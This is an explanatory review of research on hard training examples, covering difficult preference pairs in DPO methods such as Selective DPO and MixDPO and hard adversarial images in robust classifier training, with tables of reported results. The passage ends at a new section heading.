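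Reversing all the labels in this test helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversal would correct those and spoil the other 70%. If two answers are equally good, reversal replaces one arbitrary label with another. So the test shows that the hardest pairs are not mostly backwards, but a large minority could be, and many could be ambiguous. A more selective test, on UltraFeedback, reversed only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong. Mistral's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.1% to 15.4%, and Llama's from 18.2% to 19.1%. This is better evidence against reversed labels, provided that ArmoRM can recognise them.

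The difficult pairs might also come from a different distribution, so that a model trained on them last forgets what it learned from the easy pairs. Gao and colleagues therefore mixed some randomly drawn pairs into every batch of the sorted run, but this did not help. Ordinary DPO mixes easy and difficult pairs even more thoroughly, and it also did worse than training on easy pairs alone, so forgetting cannot be the main problem.

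Raising or lowering the learning rate neither reduced nor delayed the decline. This may be because, under the first-order rule for interference, a smaller step weakens interference without changing its sign. If the gradients of the difficult pairs point away from good behaviour, changing the learning rate won't reverse their direction.

### Capacity or ambiguity

The main evidence for the capacity explanation is a test with Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. Gao and colleagues trained each model ten times on Argilla-7k, from easy pairs to difficult ones, and fitted a parabola to the win rate against the share of data used. The curve peaked at 64% of the data for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

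Using a bigger model does not make a pair less ambiguous if competent people would disagree about it. The shift in the peak is therefore decent evidence that some pairs in the middle of the ranking were too difficult for the 3B model but useful to the 14B model. The examples that Gao and colleagues print from around the 60th percentile fit this explanation. They describe the labels as correct but the tasks as demanding. One task is to give the sum of an eight-digit and a fifteen-digit number without commentary, and another is to translate from Japanese into Filipino.

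The small model's problem may still be something other than capacity. Larger models have usually learned more in pretraining, so the 14B model may have known more Filipino. The 3B model could perhaps learn to translate from many worked examples, though surely not from one comparison between a good translation and a bad one. If so, the obstacle is the training method or the shortage of data. The fitted peaks are also only approximate, because a parabola has a peak even where the real curve levels off.

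The size test is least informative about the hardest fifth of the pairs, which did not help even the 14B model. The three hardest pairs that Gao and colleagues print look like bad data, and they say such pairs are likely to be mislabelled. In one, the user asks for punctuation. The rejected answer supplies it, while the preferred answer adds an unrequested description of Alaska's Inside Passage. In another, the preferred answer is about World Cup tickets and is written in a gushing, childlike voice. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answers are written in this voice. So the data push the model away from a style in some pairs and towards it in others, much like the opposed groups of images described earlier. A bigger model could perhaps memorise which style is preferred in each pair, but it would gain nothing useful.

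Conflicting preferences alone can do a lot of damage. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) compared datasets with different levels of conflict between aspects of quality, and found that DPO on the full dataset performed much worse as the conflict increased. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggests another explanation, that the preferred answers in the easy pairs may simply be better.

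The right remedy depends on why a pair is difficult. If the pair is ambiguous, it may be best to keep its margin small. *PLC-DPO* does this for pairs it classifies as ties, with the loss log(1 + e^|m|), where m is the margin. This loss is lowest when the margin is zero. But for a correct and demanding pair, such as the long addition, it would push the margin between a right answer and a wrong one toward zero. Nobody seems to have tried two fairly easy checks on the pairs that Gao and colleagues call difficult. One is to have several people relabel them, and the other is to train the small model on only the demanding ones and see whether it improves on similar held-out pairs.

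### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues turned their finding into a method called Selective DPO. It ranks all the pairs by validation loss, keeps the easiest part and runs ordinary DPO on it from easy to hard. FocalPO merely gives less weight to pairs that the model gets wrong, whereas Selective DPO removes them. With the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback, the win rates were:

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
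|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

The advertised gain of 9–16% is the increase in raw win rate, in percentage points. When win rates are adjusted for answer length, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers.

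Some of the discarded pairs were useful. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral scored 40.7% after SFT, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the Selective DPO score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute the low score to the loss of mathematical pairs and to correct answers given in the wrong format. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

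Training the six helper models on half the data each takes as much computation as three full passes, so the whole procedure takes about 3.5 times as much as ordinary DPO, plus the scoring. Smaller helpers would reduce this. A 7B model still benefited from a 3B model's ranking, though slightly less than from its own.

Gao and colleagues chose the 50% threshold using their earlier runs, scored on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and then reported results on the same prompts with a different judge. This probably inflates those results a little. But they did not use Arena-Hard to choose the threshold, and scores there also rose, by 6.6 and 8.2 points.

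More seriously, the benchmark comparison has no model trained on a random half of the data. This matters because discarding data seems to do little harm, and occasionally helps, whichever pairs are removed. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used DPO to train a Llama 3.1 8B model on a random 10% of each of four datasets. On one dataset, training on the random 10% gave a score of 19.6% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.1% for training on the full set. On the other three, it gave scores 0.2 to 1.3 points lower than the full set.

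Qi and colleagues also give the opposite advice about difficulty. They recommend training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, including negative ones, as measured by another model that has already been through DPO. Validation loss rises as the margin falls, so Selective DPO would drop pairs of just this kind. Yet their selection beat the random tenth on all four datasets, and it matched or beat the full data:

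| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

Qi and colleagues argue that pairs with small margins produce larger gradients, so the model learns more from them. But they measured the margins with a different model from the one they trained. In the trained model, every pair started with the same DPO weight of 0.5, so the argument does not explain the result. They compared their method with one they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but they describe that method as selecting for large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not how Selective DPO works. It is hard to say why the two studies disagree, because they used different starting models and scoring models and kept different shares of the data.

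### Loss that training can still remove

Validation loss shows whether other data can teach a pair, but not whether the model has already learned it. Mindermann and colleagues account for both in their selection method, RHO-LOSS, which uses what they call the reducible holdout loss:

reducible loss = current loss − loss of a model trained only on holdout data

The subtracted term is high for mislabelled examples, because a model trained on other data cannot predict a wrong label. At each step, the method trains on the examples with the highest reducible loss, so it skips both noisy examples and those the model has already learned.

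The validation loss in Selective DPO is a holdout loss of the same kind. At the start of DPO, every pair has a current loss of 0.693, so its reducible loss is 0.693 minus its validation loss, and the two methods rank the pairs identically. They come apart as training goes on. Here are two invented pairs, one easy and one demanding:

| | Holdout loss | Reducible loss at the start | Current loss later | Reducible loss later |
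|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Demanding pair | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.08 |

At first, both methods rank the easy pair higher. Once the model has learned nearly all it can from that pair, RHO-LOSS switches to the demanding one. Selective DPO never revises its ranking, so if its threshold falls between 0.40 and 0.60, it never uses the demanding pair. A mislabelled pair with a holdout loss of 0.90 and a current loss of 0.85 would have a reducible loss of −0.05, and neither method would select it.

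The subtraction also suggests a threshold that needs no evaluator, which is a validation loss of 0.693. A loss above this means that training on other pairs has pushed the pair in the wrong direction. Gao and colleagues did not test this cut-off.

Mindermann and colleagues compared selection rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, after corrupting 10% of the labels. Each rule picked a tenth of the images in every large batch:

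| Images selected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest gradient norm | 23% |
| Highest loss | 28% |
| Lowest holdout loss | 62% |
| Random | 85% |
| Highest reducible loss | 91% |

The first two rows are unusually direct evidence that training on the examples with the largest gradients can ruin a model when some labels are wrong. The third rule is the closest to Selective DPO, and it did much worse than random selection. It also reached only 60% with clean labels, compared with 87% for random selection, presumably because it kept choosing images the model had already learned. Selective DPO keeps half the data and uses each pair once, so this should affect it much less.

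Reducible loss might not work as well for preference pairs. *RA-DPO* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism, tried a related rule. It kept pairs whose label at least five of six annotators agreed on, and ranked them by how confidently the starting model contradicted that label. The ranking helped identify which label the model gave too rarely, but was uninformative about individual pairs. RHO-LOSS also adds computation to training. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists three extra steps: training the holdout model, scoring the training set with it, and running the current model on every candidate to choose each batch. A developer who uses Selective DPO already does the first two.

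### Imitating the preferred answer instead

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, object to discarding difficult pairs. They suspect that DPO handles these pairs badly because of likelihood displacement, and that the preferred answers are still worth learning from. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the easier pairs, from easy to hard, and then SFT on the preferred answers from the difficult pairs.

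They measure difficulty by the gap between the scores that a language model gave the two answers when the dataset was built. A pair counts as difficult if the gap is below 0.5, which applies to 7,387 of the roughly 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback. The scores come with the dataset, so MixDPO needs no helper models. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the win rates were:

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
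|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Selective DPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Selective DPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% |
| Mistral 7B | MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% |

MixDPO beat Selective DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard it lost with Llama and tied with Mistral. Its raw AlpacaEval 2 lead with Mistral was only 1.2 points, which could be noise because the two scores have standard errors of about 0.7 and 0.9 points. After length control, Selective DPO did slightly worse than DPO, so these runs do not reproduce the length-controlled gains that Gao and colleagues found. Its raw gain over DPO reappeared with Llama, at nearly 14 points, but was less than one point with Mistral. In a further test with Llama 3 8B Instruct, Selective DPO scored 3.3%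 and DPO scored 19.5%. The gap is so large that Selective DPO may not have been working properly.

The final SFT stage seems to help. When Pang and colleagues ran the same DPO stage but then dropped the difficult pairs instead of using them for SFT, the length-controlled win rate was clearly lower, while the raw win rate changed little. They think SFT counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overly long answers. If so, SFT on other answers might have worked too.

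One of their tests, meant to imitate errors in the scores, is also relevant here. They swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, so the hardest pairs went through DPO and the next hardest through SFT. Llama's length-controlled win rate dropped from 14.4% to 8.7%, below that of ordinary DPO, so it matters which pairs get SFT. But the drop could have come from using DPO on the hardest pairs or from no longer using SFT on them.

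MixDPO is also sensitive to its threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 sent 18,653 pairs to SFT and lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%. At 1.5, about half of the data went to SFT, and the raw win rate fell to 2.6%, far below the starting model's 10.2%. SFT on all the preferred answers, with no DPO, gave 1.7%. UltraFeedback's preferred answers are evidently poor SFT data in bulk, so it is odd that those from the most ambiguous pairs should help so much. The difficulty measure matters too. When Pang and colleagues used the gap between reward-model scores, the length-controlled win rate was 7.1%.

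The two papers measure difficulty differently, so their disagreement may not be about the same pairs. The long addition has a high validation loss, but a good rater should score its two answers very differently because one is right and the other wrong. Selective DPO might drop this pair, while MixDPO would train on it with DPO. Two good answers in different styles could get nearly equal scores and still be easy to tell apart. Gao and colleagues found that the gaps in GPT-4's ratings overlapped heavily across easy, medium and difficult pairs. Pang and colleagues report a positive correlation between the score gap and validation loss, which they present as support for their own measure. Taken literally, though, the correlation means that pairs they call easy tend to be ones that Gao and colleagues call difficult.

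The two groups also differ in size. Selective DPO drops about 30,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Even if these included all 7,387 pairs with small score gaps, MixDPO would still use DPO on about 23,000 of the pairs that Gao and colleagues consider harmful.

### Whether large gradients caused the harm

Neither study measured gradients, and their size can't be inferred from win rates. The DPO weight probably did not concentrate the update much on the difficult pairs. A pair's weight is 1 − e^(−loss), so a difficult pair with a loss of 0.9 has a weight of 0.59 and an easy pair with a loss of 0.5 has a weight of 0.39. Any strong concentration would have to come from the other factor in the gradient, the difference between the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities.

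Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, come closest to measuring whether difficult pairs supply most of the gradient. They recorded each pair's gradient norm during DPO on UltraFeedback and found that the variance was about three times as high among pairs with the most complex prompts as among those with the simplest. They count a prompt as complex when its sampled answers differ widely in perplexity. They also grouped pairs by how clearly one answer was better, but it is unclear from their labels whether the clear or the ambiguous pairs varied more. High variance within a group does not show that the group supplied most of the update.

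Li and colleagues kept every pair and trained from easy to difficult. Their method scored 35.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.6% for DPO. The same procedure with pairs in random groups scored 27.8%. This suggests that difficult pairs need not be harmful, at least when a method sorts pairs by prompt complexity as well as score gap and updates the reference model during training.

Recording each pair's parameter gradient around the point where the win rate starts to fall would help test whether large gradients did the damage. The gradient norms would show whether the difficult pairs supplied a disproportionate share of the update. The gradients' inner products with the gradient of the loss on good held-out answers would show whether the pairs were pushing the model away from those answers. A more direct test would keep the difficult pairs in the data but scale their gradients down to the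 typical norm for easy pairs, while a control run spread the same total reduction over random pairs. If the win rate recovered only when the difficult pairs were scaled down, their large gradients would be the cause. If it still fell in that run, the direction of those gradients would be the more likely cause.

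## Image classifiers trained on their hardest adversarial examples

It is still unclear whether difficult preference pairs do harm because the model cannot learn them. Image classifiers allow cleaner tests, since each image has one official label and retraining a network on a chosen set of images takes little compute. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and concern networks trained to resist attacks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm the central result, that training on the hardest images does almost nothing to help such a network resist attacks, but they explain it differently.

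### How adversarial training makes its examples

An attacker who changes an image too slightly for a person to notice can often make an accurate classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the defender's task as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over images, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

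Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The attacker picks the alteration δ that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the parameters to keep this worst-case loss low. The set S, called the budget, limits the alteration. Each colour value of a pixel is a whole number from 0 to 255, and a common budget for small photographs, 8/255, lets each value change by at most 8.

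Projected gradient descent (PGD) finds a good alteration, though not always the best one. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step

x ← Π[ x + α · sign(∇ₓL) ]

PGD takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, not the parameters. To raise the loss, it moves each colour value by the same amount α, often 2/255, in the direction of the gradient's sign. The projection Π clips any value that has left the budget. For example, a colour value of 100 may range from 92 to 108. If PGD starts it at 103 and keeps raising it, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 108. After about ten steps, the training program updates the network's parameters on the altered image as if it were an ordinary one. The next time the image comes up, PGD computes a new alteration against the updated network.

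Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, so a single PGD run is probably about as damaging as any other gradient-based attack.

Training on the hardest adversarial examples keeps the loss high on images near a class boundary. In ordinary training, a network can reduce the loss on a correctly classified image by becoming more confident. This fails under attack if a boundary lies within the attack's budget, the largest change it can make to the image. A perfect attack can then move the image to the boundary or past it, where the correct class has a probability of 0.5 or less. The loss is therefore at least 0.69, and the gradient on the correct answer's logit has a size of at least 0.5, however confident the network is about the original image. To reduce the loss further, the network has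 to move the boundary, which may bring it within reach of images on the other side. Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks takes a much larger network than classifying unaltered images does.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

An ordinary classifier can usually train until it fits every training image without getting worse on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this is not true of adversarial training. They measured robust error, the error rate on test images that PGD has altered. On CIFAR-10, it reached its lowest point soon after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate, and then rose while the error on altered training images kept falling. They found this robust overfitting on every dataset they tried:

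| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the parameters from the best point in training. Test error can't fairly be used to choose that point, so Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out training images. A ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer network) chosen this way had a robust error of 46.9%, against 46.7% at the point with the lowest robust test error. Early stopping also accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. Plain PGD training, when stopped early, did as well as TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training with a reported robust error of 43.4%.

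No other remedy did better on its own than early stopping. At the end of training, robust error was 48.8% and 49.1% with two kinds of data augmentation, and 53.0% and 55.2% with two penalties on large parameters. Wider networks were more robust overall but still overfitted. Adding extra images with machine-made labels reduced robust error substantially, to 40.2%, but only in combination with early stopping.

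### Training on only the hardest images

Early stopping avoids the damage but does not explain it. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause in individual images. They ranked the training images by their average loss under attack across all epochs. An image's score is the share of training images with a higher average loss, with ties counting half, so the hardest images score near 0 and the easiest near 1.

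They then trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each class, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The network trained on random images overfit, but the one trained on the easiest images did not. PGD training on the hardest images failed, with robust test accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing. Different learning rates, another optimizer and a run of 600 epochs did not help. The pattern was the same on SVHN, and it weakened as the budget shrank.

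Many of the very hardest images are ambiguous or have the wrong label, so bad data might seem to explain the failure. But ordinary training on hard images still gave useful accuracy. In this experiment the two kinds of training used different images, because Liu and colleagues ranked difficulty separately for each. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ran the comparison with the same images for both:

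| Training images | Ordinary training, unaltered test images | PGD training, unaltered test images | PGD training, altered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 78.5% | 61.6% | 39.6% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 77.6% | 19.9% | 8.7% |

An ordinary classifier learned nearly as much from the hardest images as from the easiest, so most of the hardest must have sensible labels. They are hard for a model that has to resist an attack.

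### What happens when the network fits them

Networks are not normally trained on hard images alone, so Liu and colleagues also trained one on all of CIFAR-10. They divided the images into ten groups by difficulty and tracked the average loss of four of the groups. At first, the loss fell fastest on the easiest group. Late in training, when the robust test error rose, it fell fastest on the hardest and fourth-hardest groups.

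The timing is suggestive, but the learning rate also drops around then, so removing the images is a better test. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest 10,000 images, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%. Removing the easiest 10,000 lowered it to 49.7%, so the gain did not come simply from having less data. The gain began to shrink when more than about a fifth of the images were removed.

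A further experiment tested whether the network had learned anything general from the hard images. A network trained on all 50,000 images classified up to 100% of the hardest 5,000 correctly under attack. A network trained on the other 45,000 got about 0% of those 5,000 right, although it did much better on easy images it had never seen. Some of this gap is expected, since the hardest images are by definition the ones networks tend to get wrong. Still, the gap is good evidence that the network eventually fits these images by memorising them.

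The network barely improves on the hardest images for much of training, and the damage comes when it finally does. This differs from a case where the loss on hard examples never falls. Here, a falling training loss on the hardest images is a warning sign.

### What the theory explains

Liu and colleagues support their account with theorems about two kinds of model. The first is a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. An attack that can move any image a distance ε moves each one straight towards the boundary, so every image's margin, its distance from the boundary, shrinks by the same amount. The hardest images started with the smallest margins, so they remain the closest. Liu and colleagues prove that adversarial training ends with the boundary that keeps the nearest training images as far away as possible, which means that only the hardest images determine where it goes.

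This result requires a boundary that separates all the training images even under attack, and more numbers per image than there are images. It also has an awkward consequence, which is that ordinary training ends with the same boundary. So the linear theory does not explain why adversarial training overfits more. It shows only that attacks expose a bad boundary more harshly. Suppose the class centres lie 3 units from the ideal boundary, and the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 1. If training on hard images gives a boundary whose direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the ideal one, and training on easy images gives 0.8, the error rates are:

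| Distance the attack can move an image | Trained on hard images | Trained on easy images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 8.1% |

The gap grows from 6 points to 23 although neither boundary has moved. The theorem behind this calculation assumes that images come from bell-shaped clusters whose centres lie on one line, and that all the training images are equally hard. It also requires each image to have far more pixel values than there are training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, which would allow a training set of about 70 images.

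The second kind of model can be nonlinear, and the theorem concerns its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. When this constant is high, small changes to an image can have large effects. Suppose two images are 20 units apart, and the network must output +1 for one and −1 for the other. The output has to change by 2 over 20 units, a slope of 0.1. If it must also stay constant within 8 units of each image, only 4 units remain for the change, and the slope rises to 0.5. Hard images tend to lie closer to images of other classes, which narrows this gap, and larger perturbation budgets narrow it further.

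The theorem puts a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, and the limit rises with

γ = σ² + h² − C

where σ² measures how uncertain the label is given the image, h measures how far an attack within the budget can shift the output, and C is the mean squared error on the altered training images. The limit thus rises with label uncertainty, generally with the budget, and as the network fits the training set more closely. The proof assumes two classes, training images of equal difficulty, bounded parameters and a data distribution on which any smooth function stays near its average for most images. It also applies only when γ is not negative, so the network must already fit its training data well.

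The theorem's limit is numerically very weak because it shrinks as the network gets more parameters. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 11 million parameters and generous values for the unknown constants, it is roughly 0.004. The measurements are more persuasive. At 8/255, the estimated Lipschitz constant was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest, and at 2/255 it was 12 times as high. These estimates are upper limits, so they are consistent with the direction the theorem predicts but don't strictly test it. The theory also assumes that difficult images are those with uncertain labels, which fits the hardest images poorly if an ordinary classifier can learn from them so well.

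### Random labels and unstable gradients

A network might also fail on hard images because it lacks the capacity to fit them. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested capacity by giving the CIFAR-10 images random labels. Such labels have no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising each image. PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES, using the same network design, reached nearly 100% accuracy on altered training images. With the true labels, both methods fitted the training set almost perfectly.

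TRADES combines the loss on the original image with a penalty for predicting something different on the altered one. The network can memorise the originals first and then extend each label to nearby images. PGD training uses only altered images, which change whenever the network does. A small change in the parameters can make a different alteration the most damaging one, so the next gradient on the same photograph may point in a different direction. Dong and colleagues prove that when the parameters change, the gradient can change by up to 2εK more than in ordinary training, where ε is the maximum size of the alteration and K is the rate at which the gradient varies with the image.

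This is only an upper limit, so they also measured the actual change in the gradient. When they moved the parameters slightly from their starting values, the PGD gradient changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and of the ordinary loss changed smoothly. PGD gradients on the same data were also less similar from one epoch to the next. The most convincing evidence is that PGD training fitted the random labels when they began with the original images and gradually shifted the weight to the altered ones. Changing the architecture, optimizer, perturbation budget or number of attack steps had not worked.

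The network could therefore learn the randomly labelled images, but not through standard PGD training. Large gradients can achieve little if successive steps on the same image go in different directions. This explains at most part of the failure on the hardest 10,000 photographs, because in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a different optimizer fitted those photographs better and test accuracy still stayed near chance.

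### Softer labels

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to training with standard labels, which set the target probability of the correct class to 1 for every altered version of an image within the budget. For an image near a decision boundary, that target is too high for the worst altered version, so even a correct label acts like a noisy one. In support, they found that robust overfitting did not occur at small budgets, and that largely the same images were hard for two networks trained from different random starts, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

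Their remedy, temporal ensembling, penalises a network for departing from a running average of its own earlier predictions, so it stays unsure about images that it was unsure about before. They compared it with label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for every image, and with co-teaching, in which two networks filter out suspect examples for each other. The table gives ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a set of attacks stronger than PGD alone:

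| Training | Best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| PGD with label smoothing | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| PGD with co-teaching | 49.6% | 48.5% |
| PGD with temporal ensembling | 50.6% | 49.6% |

Filtering examples and softening their labels each removed most of the decline, which supports the idea that fitting certain examples too closely causes it. In 2026, Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by softening labels in proportion to each image's difficulty. This raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 54.0%, while spreading the same average smoothing evenly over all images gave only 52.0%.

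Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, explain the benefit of soft labels without reference to hard images. Several classes can share a feature, as cars and trucks share wheels. Recognising wheels helps a network tell a car from a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck", which a standard label penalises. Wei and colleagues found that networks relied on shared features most when they were most robust and less after overfitting, and that this drop was smaller when the perturbation budget was small. Training on another network's softer predictions largely prevented the drop. These findings are correlational and don't rule out a role for hard images. Networks may well abandon shared features because training is removing the last of the loss on hard images, but Wei and colleagues did not test this.

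### Hard images and early stopping

A network may learn something from the hard images before it memorises them, in which case dropping them from the start would be a mistake. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, then the easiest 20,000, and so on up to the full set. When they used a validation set to decide when to stop training, larger sets gave better robustness, even though each addition was harder than the last. Without early stopping, larger sets did not always help.

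The gains from removal are compatible with this. In their main comparison of remedies, Lee and colleagues trained on all the images for 90 epochs before dropping the hardest 10%. Robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points against a strong attack but fell by 0.3 against PGD. At a budget of 2/255, dropping the images lowered accuracy against both attacks. It therefore seems best to use hard images early and to limit how closely the network fits them later. One way to do this is to give them less weight, as Liu and colleagues did. Other researchers have given them more weight, however, and Yu and colleagues (2022) aimed their remedy at images with small losses.

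Hard training images also improve accuracy on unaltered photographs, and removing the hardest 10,000 cut it from 87.2% to 84.7%. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) had already found that memorising unusual images improves accuracy on similar test images but hardly makes the network more robust on them. A developer who wants accuracy on both unaltered and adversarial images has to compromise. Removing hard images may also improve robustness without adversarial training. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) reports that ordinary training on an easy 60% of CIFAR-10 made networks more robust on easy images, but it tested them with a perturbation budget a tenth of the usual size.

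### Whether larger networks can learn them

Liu and colleagues treated difficulty as a property of the image and the attack. They report that an image's score differed by only about 0.03 on average between ResNet-18 and a much larger network, compared with about a third for unrelated rankings. This comparison may have used unaltered images, because its figure for two ResNet-18 runs, 0.0189, matches the one the paper gives elsewhere for ordinary training, whereas two PGD runs differed by 0.0857. In any case, a ranking doesn't measure how many images a network can learn, so two networks may agree on the order even if one learns far more of them.

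In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks for each of four network designs, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and stopped each network at its most robust point. They call a training image robustly unlearnable for a design if all 60 networks misclassified it. There were 8,979 such images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18, and 1,697 and 1,559 for two large networks. They conclude that unlearnability depends on the network as well as the image.

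That is probably right, but the counts may exaggerate the effect of size. Four of the six methods were forms of distillation, in which a network learns from the predictions of an already robust teacher. With one of these teachers, size made little difference, as ResNet-18 misclassified 10,464 images and the largest network misclassified 9,682. With plain PGD training, the number fell from 8,360 to 2,608. A large network can classify a training image correctly because it has memorised it. These counts do not distinguish memorising from learning, but leaving the images out of training and testing on them afterwards would.

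Lee and Chung also found that teachers that were confident about the unlearnable images tended to make the student overfit, while unsure teachers protected against overfitting. According to their theory, the overfitting happens because a student that cannot represent the feature that makes the teacher confident can match the teacher only by memorising noise. The proof assumes that the student lacks this capacity and shows what follows, but it does not show that real networks lack it.

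### The size of the gradients

The evidence that hard examples had large gradients is better for these classifiers than for preference pairs. Lee and colleagues measured the length of each image's loss gradient with respect to the logits, though not the parameters. They compared the hardest and easiest 10,000 images after the learning rate had dropped. As the perturbation budget increased from 0 to 8/255, the gradients stayed small for easy images but grew considerably for hard ones.

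They also prove that, for a linear classifier and a moderate budget, an attack widens the difference in gradient length between a hard example and an easy one. This does not mean that the hard example's share grows. Take two correctly classified images with margins of 1 and 6, and an attack that subtracts 3 from each. The gradients on the logit change as follows:

| | Hard image | Easy image | Difference | Ratio |
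|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.269 | 0.0025 | 0.27 | 109 |
| After the attack | 0.881 | 0.047 | 0.83 | 19 |

The difference triples while the ratio falls to about a sixth. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem for the claim that attacks concentrate the gradient on hard images.

Removing the hard images removes their gradients entirely, so it cannot show whether the size or the direction of those gradients did the damage. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues replaced the labels of the hardest 5,000 images with random ones, which changes the direction in which those images push the network. Robust accuracy stayed about the same as with the original labels, whereas random labels on the easiest 5,000 lowered it. This suggests that the original labels on the hard images do no more for robustness than random ones, so the harm probably comes from memorising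 those images, whatever their labels.

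## Whether reweighting hard examples makes classifiers robust

If memorising hard images makes a network less robust, the obvious remedy is to give those images less influence. A well-known method from 2020 gave them more influence, with large reported gains that disappeared under a better attack. However, a careful later study attributes robust overfitting to images with small losses.

### More weight for images that break quickly

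Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, argued that adversarial training spends too much of a network's limited capacity on images that are already safe. Late in training, most images survive the attack, and Zhang and colleagues thought that these crowd out the few vulnerable ones and so cause robust overfitting. Their method, GAIRAT, counts the number of PGD steps κ that an image survives out of a maximum K, and multiplies its loss by

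weight = ½ [ 1 + tanh( λ + 5 − 10κ/K ) ]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and λ shifts the cut-off. The method then rescales the weights to average 1. With K = 10 and λ = 0, the weight before rescaling is 1.00 for an image that survives no steps, 0.50 for one that survives five and 0.00005 for one that survives all ten. An image that the network gets wrong before the attack counts as surviving no steps, so a mislabelled image tends to get the highest weight. Zhang and colleagues mention that such outliers could be discarded, but they did not discard them.

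They tested a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a 20-step PGD attack and a stronger one that runs 40 steps from each of five starting points. The accuracies below are from the best point in training. Friendly adversarial training, discussed again below, takes the opposite approach.

| Training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 5 × 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| Friendly | 89.2% | 51.2% | 46.1% |
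| GAIRAT | 85.8% | 57.8% | 55.6% |

A gain of four to six points is large for this field. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that GAIRAT did better against some attacks than others.

### How a network can look robust

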